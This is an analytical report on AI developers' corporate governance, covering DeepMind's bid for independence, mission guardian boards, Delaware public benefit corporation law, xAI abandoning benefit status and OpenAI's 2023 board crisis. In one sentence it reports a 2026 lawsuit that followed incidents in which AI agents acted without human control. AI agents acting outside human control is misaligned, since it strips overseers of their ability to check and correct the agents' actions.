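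DeepMind's managers then spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure. One proposal was a partial spin-off. Another was a legal form like a nonprofit's. According to an account carried by Techyes, the founders reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

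Google had little financial reason to agree. Singh (2021) points out in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. A board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's directors have the same legal duties as those of any other British company. *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, DeepMind's statement for the 2024 financial year, describes how they meet the duty to promote the company's success while considering employees, customers and others. British law defines that success as benefit to shareholders and lets them remove a director by majority vote. If Google wanted to release a model and DeepMind's directors refused, Google could replace them.

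In return, DeepMind got an owner that could pay for years of unprofitable research and supply the computing power. It did not have to seek new investors every year or two, or give each of them a veto. In October 2015, less than two years after the sale, its program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion. DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when another company was competing with Google to buy it. Afterward, its main leverage was probably that its researchers could leave, which was not enough to win independence in 2021.

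### The argument that guardians do too much

DeepMind fits the usual complaint that mission guardians do too little. Fried and Reiter trace the opposite danger, that guardians do too much, to a lack of incentives and accountability. A company can reward directors for raising profits by paying them in shares, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well enough. Guardians who choose their own successors also lack accountability, and Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals." They use the term "double trouble" for cases where such guardians harm both the investors and the mission.

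Fried and Reiter identify three companies with guardians of this kind and find a crisis at two of them. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but a licensee whose contract was due to expire became the permanent owner of the local business instead. At OpenAI, the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he soon returned and most of the directors left. Anthropic, the third company, has avoided a similar crisis, perhaps because its investors have a supermajority override. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI developers would do much for society, since competitors without guardians could take any profitable business those developers refuse.

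Fried's most persuasive point, made in an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, is that a structure has to work for the long term, under successors who may be less congenial than the people there now. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had sat on its board before the sale, so Unilever knew whom it was dealing with. By 2021 the directors had been choosing their own replacements for two decades. An AI developer's investors would face the same uncertainty about who will hold such power in twenty years.

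### How well the evidence supports it

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. Even if they were a random sample, two failures out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true failure rate. The count also includes Ben & Jerry's as a failure, although it went two decades without open conflict. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well for a long time, or even indefinitely.

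The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period around the July 2021 announcement, but they note that it also published disappointing results at about that time. A news story they cite reports a fall of as much as 6%, which its headline attributes to rising commodity prices. On a market value of about $150 billion, 6% is $9 billion, so the poor results could explain nearly all of the loss.

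Gioino gives larger figures, with a fall of 8% in the first week and a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But a longer period includes more unrelated events, such as Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. A better test would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the few days between the announcement and the results.

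The pension funds' sales are easier to attribute to the dispute. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, which is less than 1% of Unilever's value. Selling existing shares takes no money from the company, although it may lower the share price a little. The lawsuits and settlement payments were direct costs, but much smaller than the market losses.

Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what would have happened without them. Unilever wanted sales to continue, so the ice cream would probably have stayed on sale in the West Bank anyway. The directors did lose their chance to refuse a future license, but that is a smaller setback than turning no sales into permanent sales. Fried and Reiter also give little weight to the directors' other aims, such as the factory, the ingredient standards and the foundation's grants.

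The dispute could equally show that the guardians had too little power. If Unilever had needed the directors' consent to transfer the business, and the directors could have enforced that requirement in court, sales might have ended as they wanted and investors might have lost more. The worst outcome for both sides seems most likely when guardians can start a fight with the owner but cannot win it. Fried and Reiter come close to this explanation when they suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. They add that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

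Magnum's removal of the directors also complicates the claim that guardians at Ben & Jerry's were fully insulated from investors. Fried and Reiter answer that the legality of the removal is in dispute, and that everyone involved treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. Their second point fairly describes 2021 to 2025, but an owner that can disqualify guardians by changing the bylaws comes close to having the power to override them, unless the directors win what remains of their case.

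Fried disclosed that he had worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but the disclosure does not name the side that hired him. That work is a reason to check the paper's more contested judgments against other sources. One such judgment is its conclusion that the 2021 decision fell outside the company's historical social mission. The paper points to the mission's stated priorities, such as sustainability and philanthropy, and to the word "nonpartisan" in the charter. The directors' brief cites a 1988 product that protested Cold War military spending, and a license term requiring the board's consent to launch products in countries with significant human rights abuses.

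### Replies from defenders of mission boards

Cohen, the co-founder, sees the board changes as an attempt to undermine the independence of the company's social mission. He told Wells-Spackman that the issue was whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with." If taking such stands is part of the mission, a public fight with the owner can mean that the board members are doing their job. Cohen has also accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future, while Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice," according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026). Some investors also seem to value the board. BakeryAndSnacks mentions a group of Magnum shareholders who asked how the company would preserve its independence.

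*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) gives a more systematic defense, comparing Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the classified advertising site Craigslist. It found that the independent directors' control of board seats had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. Capped returns, general veto rights and mission statements in a charter offered little practical protection.

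That article appeared in spring 2025, months before Magnum emptied the board, so its finding about resilience now looks too optimistic. Its ranking may still be right, since the board seats protected the mission for two decades before the contract failed, so far, to protect them. Van den Hoek also concludes that the sale to Unilever decided Ben & Jerry's fate, and advises founders with a social mission to keep control of the governance rights themselves.

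## Public benefit corporation law, 2013 to 2026

Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind relied on promises from a single buyer. Founders can instead build a mission into the company's legal form by making it a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns. Delaware has offered this form since 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company both use it. It gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but members of the public cannot sue to make them do so, and investors with a majority of the votes can still replace the directors.

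### What the statute requires

The rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in a subchapter of the Delaware Code, sections 361 to 368. Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to a PBC except where the subchapter has a different rule. The subchapter has no different rule for electing or removing directors, so stockholders choose the board as they would in any other corporation.

Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, for people or interests other than stockholders. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's stated benefit, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." A board could cite that purpose to justify withholding a model because it is dangerous or releasing the same model because it is useful.

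Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. It does not rank or weight the three. Directors meet their duties to stockholders if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning stock alone does not create a conflict, so a founder with a large stake can usually vote to release a risky model and still count as disinterested.

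Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The original 2013 act only allowed companies to add this protection to their charters, but it became the default in 2020.

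Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of success. The board picks the objectives and standards and judges its own performance. The corporation does not have to publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it.

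### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares, individually or together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million. Plaintiffs suing a developer worth $100 billion would need a stake worth about $2 billion if it is private, but $2 million, or 0.002% of the shares, if it is listed.

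A stock listing therefore makes it much easier for safety-minded stockholders to qualify to sue. They could pool their holdings to reach $2 million. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, they generally must also have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. They would still have to show that the directors had a conflict, had not informed themselves or had made an indefensible choice.

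Members of the public cannot sue directors for failing to balance competing interests properly. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by an unsafe model may still have a claim under other laws. The subchapter also gives the state attorney general no enforcement role. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* raised this objection to OpenAI's first restructuring plan, warning that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would lose their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

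Outside groups have to sue under other laws. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute that covers ordinary corporations like Google as well as PBCs.

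### The falling vote to leave

Delaware at first made it hard for a company to become a PBC and fairly hard to stop being one. The legislature made both easier in 2015 and again in 2020.

| Rule from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
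| 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

Delaware amended its public benefit corporation law mainly to help companies adopt the form. Stockholders who opposed a conversion could originally ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. These appraisal rights often deterred conversions, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). The legislature removed them for listed companies in 2015 and for the rest in 2020. The law firm WSGR knew of no listed Delaware corporation that had converted between those two changes. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, converted in 2021.

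But the 2020 amendments made it equally easy to give up PBC status, as Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. Suppose a private AI developer's investors hold 55% of the votes, its founders 35% and its employees 10%. Under the two-thirds rule, the founders alone could have blocked the company from giving up PBC status, because the other holders have only 65%. Now the investors can end that status without anyone else's votes, though they may first have to elect a board that will propose the change.

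The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the PBC form still has when stockholders can abandon it so easily. I think it has very little for a company worried about investor control, unless the charter adds further protection. Anyone with enough votes to elect directors who ignore the mission also has enough to remove it from the charter. Delaware could have made it easier to become a PBC without making it easier to stop being one, and in 2020 almost all other states with similar laws still required a supermajority. A Delaware company can still write the two-thirds rule into its charter, where a bare majority could not repeal it.

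### A lawsuit over a delayed model

Suppose the same developer is worth $100 billion. It finds a safety problem in a new model, postpones the release for six months and gives up $3 billion in revenue. An investor with 3% of the shares sues the directors.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may help employees, communities or the wider public only if their main aim is to improve the stockholders' bottom line, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016). If an investor sued over a decision to withhold a harmful release at a cost of $3 billion, the directors would answer that the release could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The investor would almost certainly lose, because under the business judgment rule a court would not ask whether an informed and disinterested board had given up too much money to avoid those harms. Lawfare says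 this gives safety-minded managers significant leeway, but that legal and social norms still push them toward profit.

The directors would be more legally exposed if their minutes recorded that the delay would never pay for itself and that they chose it to benefit the public. Even then, the outcome is debatable. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) note in *The Future or Fancy?* that at least one of them disputes the common view that corporate law requires directors to maximize stockholders' wealth.

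In a PBC the directors could put that reason in writing. They would only have to show that they weighed the lost revenue against the danger and reached a decision a sensible person could approve. The investor would probably lose this case too, so PBC status mainly lets the directors admit their reason openly and has less effect on who wins.

| | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over the delay | Any stockholder at the time | Holders of at least 2% of the shares |
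| Justification the directors need | Long-term value to stockholders | A defensible balance of the three interests |
| Can they admit the delay will never pay for itself? | At some legal risk | Yes |
| Can investors with 55% of the votes replace them? | Yes | Yes |

The law allows a board to delay a release for tests but rarely requires it to, and it gives the same protection to a board that skips them. If the directors had released the model at once and a stockholder had sued them for neglecting the public benefit, they could have replied that they had weighed the danger and thought the revenue and the model's usefulness mattered more.

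With 55% of the votes, the investors can normally replace the directors with people who favor an immediate release, without going to court. Unless the charter forbids it, they can do this by written consent, without waiting for a meeting. The new directors have the same balancing duty and the same protection as the old ones.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) write that venture investors frequently hold most of the voting power in the startups they fund. They cite, for example, NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% and a founder with 3%. PBC status can protect a safety decision only if something else, such as founders' extra votes or a trust that elects directors, keeps investors from taking over the board.

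PBC status may make more difference when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so far above its advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it. That would have been true even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price. But lawyers have warned that there is little precedent on takeovers of PBCs, and stockholders who want the money could still vote the directors out.

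### What venture investors put into PBCs

Dorff and colleagues made the most detailed study of how PBC status affects fundraising. They obtained a list of Delaware PBCs from the state, looked for investments between 2013 and 2019, and found 707 funding rounds at 295 companies, worth over $2.5 billion in total. Ten companies received more than half of the money. Most of the leading investors were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, so PBC status did not stop ordinary venture capital firms from investing.

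However, PBCs raised less per round. The study compared them with other startups funded by the same group of investors and excluded investments by wealthy individuals.

| Stage | Median PBC round | Median round at other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |
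| All stages | $2 million | $2.9 million |

The later-stage gap would worry an AI developer most because its computing bills are largest then, but the gap is based on only 75 PBC rounds. In a regression that controlled for stage, company age, industry and year, doubling the size of a round was also associated with about 15% lower odds that the company was a PBC.

Dorff and colleagues suggest that investors may have invested less to limit their risk with an unfamiliar form, but they acknowledge other possible explanations. The PBCs may have been less ambitious companies that asked for less. On the other hand, the comparison covers only investors who had backed at least one PBC, so it may understate investors' reluctance by leaving out funds that refused to back any.

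Dorff and colleagues also tested the suspicion that companies use the form mainly for marketing. PBCs that sold to consumers raised about $13.7 million each on average, twice as much as other PBCs. The researchers could not tell whether this was because investors valued the label for its appeal to shoppers or because a real commitment brings in customers.

These figures are a poor guide to how a sought-after AI developer would fare. The largest PBC round in the data was $300 million, whereas Lévesque cites a $13 billion round that Anthropic raised in September 2025, about five times what all 295 companies had raised over the whole period. Before the AI boom, Dorff and colleagues suggested that investors accept a legal form they dislike, much as they accept a smaller stake, when they have too much money for too few promising startups. If so, AI developers that are PBCs could find it harder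 to raise money on good terms once investors have more choice. Sam Altman saw some disadvantage even in 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI might find fundraising easier as a "fully normal company."

### Listed PBCs and the missing lawsuits

Few PBCs have listed their shares, and those that did so before Anthropic were much smaller. Ortutay's examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* examined the charters of all nineteen PBCs that were or had been listed, excluding those that went public by merging with a shell company. It compared each charter with those of twenty ordinary corporations of similar size. Some of the PBCs had several terms that strengthened their commitment to the mission, while others had none and relied on the statute's weak defaults. PBCs whose law firms had more relevant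 experience were more likely to have such terms, so some of the weak charters may reflect poor advice more than insincerity.

The shoe company Allbirds shows how a listed PBC can give up its status. Dorff and colleagues had used it as an example of a company whose environmental mission helped its brand. In the spring of 2026, after agreeing to sell that brand, Allbirds announced that it would rent out computing power for AI. It asked stockholders to approve deleting the charter's references to environmental conservation as its public benefit, according to Fortune (2026). Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes for the charter amendment and 28,038 against. Stocktwits' *BIRD Stock To Finally Take Flight?* reported that the company, now called Smartbird, then filed to remove its PBC status. With so little opposition, a two-thirds voting requirement might not have stopped the change.

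Suits to enforce the balancing duty are scarce. In 2021 Dorff and colleagues named the lack of case law as one of the main obstacles to wider use of the public benefit corporation. Ortutay still describes the form's effect on companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI as "uncharted territory." The scarcity of suits does not show that boards have balanced well, because the people with most reason to complain have no right to sue, and stockholders have little reason to enforce a duty that may cost them money. Stockholders who won would more likely get a court order than damages.

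Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by J. Haskell Murray, which found that only 8% of a sample of benefit corporations, other states' equivalent of the public benefit corporation, had produced a benefit report. None of the four state laws Murray examined set an express penalty for not producing one.

Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the PBC form affects conduct. She concludes that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the PBC form, because it covers only three companies and they compete for the same customers. Still, her conclusion is what one would expect under a statute that lets directors decide how to balance mission against money.

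### How xAI dropped its status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation for about thirteen months. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation in April, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment." When the status became public months later, The Decoder reported that Nevada law would require xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, neither of which Delaware requires.

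In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and gave up its benefit corporation status without announcing it. In November 2024 it sued OpenAI and told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation, and it repeated this claim as late as May 2025. Fortune still listed xAI as a benefit corporation that month, and JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* analyzed the risks and rewards of the structure after xAI had abandoned it.

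The change became public in August 2025, fifteen months after it happened. The Future of Life Institute credits Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology, with uncovering it. One of the nonprofit's lawyers now represents the groups suing Anthropic and OpenAI in California. News outlets reported the change, and The Information (2025) noted that the status would have required xAI to disclose its environmental and social impact.

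Allbirds, as a listed company, had to put its change to a public vote and report the result to the securities regulator within days. xAI was private, so outsiders could learn of its change only by checking the state's corporate records.

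## OpenAI's nonprofit control and capped returns, 2015 to 2023

In 2019 OpenAI sold investors a share of its profits without any vote for directors. They therefore could not replace the directors, as investors who hold most of the votes in a public benefit corporation can. Contracts capped what investors could earn, and a nonprofit's board controlled the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 tested that control.

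### Why a nonprofit needed investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. According to an article by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, Altman had written to Musk earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

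A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, does not let donors sue to enforce directors' duties. Typically only directors and the state attorney general can, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

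Donations did not pay for enough computing power. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who became chief scientist, testified in 2026 that after the win OpenAI realized it would "need a big computer." According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he also testified that Musk, one of OpenAI's funders, accepted a for-profit structure but insisted on control and most of the economic interest. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018, before OpenAI had any investors.

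### The 2019 structure

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI 2019, *OpenAI LP*). It moved most of its employees, about 100 people, into a for-profit partnership that the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The operating business later became a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC.

Only the nonprofit's directors could elect or remove one another, so investors had no vote on who ran the company. Investors and employees also had to sign agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles rather than a corporate charter, first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI created this duty in a contract, the company's operating agreement. The contract ranked the mission above profit, which the law on public benefit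 corporations does not do.

Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at one time. When the mission and investors' interests might conflict, including over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. These rules still allowed some ties to investors. Reid Hoffman was one of the eight directors in March 2019, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors.

OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." It added that nobody could be sure what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest its cash instead of paying it out. Investors who accepted these terms would have had trouble suing over profits the board gave up for safety.

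OpenAI also kept AGI out of Microsoft's license. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would then end, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI could choose whether to license any particular technology.

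The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that this definition is awkward to use in a contract. For example, a system might do most office work but no physical work, and the board would have to decide whether that counted. By declaring that a system met the definition, the board could in principle deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology without anyone else's vote, but this would also have upset Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power.

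### What the cap did

OpenAI capped returns for its first investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any excess would go to the nonprofit.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor receives | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
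| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of the company, and later funding rounds diluted that to 0.5%. The company would have to be worth $200 billion before the cap limited the investor's return. Until then, the investor would gain from each extra dollar of profit just as in an ordinary company. So the cap did little to reduce pressure for profit in OpenAI's early years. It mainly determined who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously successful.

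A cap can still put off investors who are betting on returns above it. Suppose an investor sees a 1% chance of a 1,000-fold return, a 9% chance of a tenfold return and a 90% chance of losing everything. The expected return is 10.9 times the investment without a cap and only 1.9 times with a 100-fold cap. The cap would not reduce the expected return for an investor who thought a tenfold return was the best possible outcome.

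OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, so it is unclear how tightly it limited the company's returns. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates a limit of $1.3 trillion by applying the 100-fold figure to Microsoft's $13 billion investment. The actual limit may have been lower, because Microsoft was not in the first round and OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples for later investors. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its investment, so even a tenfold cap would have allowed it.

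OpenAI later loosened the caps. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the 100-fold cap rise over time. If a cap rose by 20% a year, it would reach about 620-fold after ten years, and the most an investor could receive on $10 million would rise from $1 billion to $6.2 billion. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025.

Every increase in a cap on investors' returns reduces what the nonprofit could receive, and the nonprofit's own board controlled the company. Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert for their suit against OpenAI. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Both could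 be right, because the nonprofit could have made a poor bargain and still hold a very valuable stake.

### Microsoft's position without votes

By 2023 Microsoft had made three investments in OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter put its stake in the for-profit company at 49%. Microsoft could not elect any directors. The three deals did give it an exclusive license to commercialize OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected commercialization.

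Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers. A substantial part of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in cloud computing credits, and by November 2023 OpenAI had reportedly received only a fraction of the $10 billion promised that year.

The nonprofit had moved its employees into the for-profit company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. The directors therefore relied on information from the executives they were supposed to supervise. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors" but needed its leaders to keep the board informed.

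### November 17 to 22, 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members: Brockman, who chaired it, Altman, Sutskever, McCauley, the AI researcher Helen Toner and the former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman's conduct, according to RTÉ, and had written a report at other directors' request. All four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman, and they needed no approval from Microsoft or any other investor.

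On Friday, November 17, the board told Altman on a video call that it was firing him and removing him from the board. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did, and said it remained committed to the partnership.

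By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to bring Altman back, according to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite. OpenAI's senior managers were also negotiating for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission."

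On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad," as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*.

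The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares to outside investors, some of whom were pulling out. On Tuesday, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were still working to bring Altman back.

On November 22, 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained an observer seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

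No court had ordered the reversal, and no investor had voted on it. The directors could legally have refused.

### Disputed motives

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. According to Fried and Reiter, safety concerns were apparently at least part of the reason. Sutskever's report supports both accounts, since in it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

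The two explanations overlap, because a board cannot oversee safety if it doubts what the chief executive tells it. McCauley said the board was concerned about complaints from senior leaders, lies and resistance to oversight. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that the model did not need one. Schizer testified that if this was true, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

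Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had signed the letter demanding his return. An employee could distrust Altman and still think dismissing him this way would destroy the company.

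Witnesses and press accounts also differ on Microsoft's role. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). He called OpenAI's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he wanted to keep its people from joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* (Courthouse News).

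Text messages from that month show Microsoft executives discussing candidates for the new board with Altman. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. The messages do not prove that Microsoft had a veto over who joined the board.

Most of the witnesses had money or a reputation to protect. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case concerned OpenAI's treatment of its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle why the board had dismissed Altman.

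### Why the board gave way

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Before the offer, a director might have thought it better for OpenAI to collapse than to build AGI under a chief executive the board could not trust. But once Microsoft had made the offer, a collapse would probably have moved the same people, under Altman, to Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board above it and already had the computers and a license to much of the technology.

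This made the board's position worse than in Weiss's model, where refusing an investor's demand closes the company and leaves society with nothing. The directors could expect the work to continue whether or not they held out. If they gave in, they could at least negotiate over who would replace them. Sutskever called his reversal "a Hail Mary" and said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

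The employees' motives are harder to establish, but their financial interest was large. The share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion when it closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion in the previous sale. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price could sell it for almost $2.8 million. Microsoft's offer would also have made it easier to quit.

But employees may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a decision the board had barely explained. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup." Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees with doubts also had a reason to sign, because they might otherwise have been left at a company that most of the staff had quit. So the 91% who signed did not necessarily all put profit first.

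### The criticism that guardians do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its main idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social goals even when many stockholders share them. Suppose a buyer who plans to make a company pollute more offers a stockholder an extra $100 for their shares. The stockholder would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution but has only a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. Refusing is therefore worth one cent to the stockholder, who will sell. Managers who expect such bids may pollute first to keep control.

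The Harvard chapter argues that private AI companies drift for a different reason. Startups cannot afford to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers fully in cash, so they pay partly in equity. Equity gives workers more to gain from a risky success, whereas workers on ordinary salaries tend to want a stable employer. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders." They want profit as much as stockholders do and can cripple the company by leaving, and taking votes away from outside investors does not reduce that power.

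This is the chapter's explanation for why OpenAI's defenses against investors failed, though it is admittedly speculative. Later events are consistent with drift. Shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee who left after OpenAI dissolved her team, testified that it would be hard to achieve the mission without such work. OpenAI offered team members other jobs, so ending a team is weaker evidence of drift than ending the research would be.

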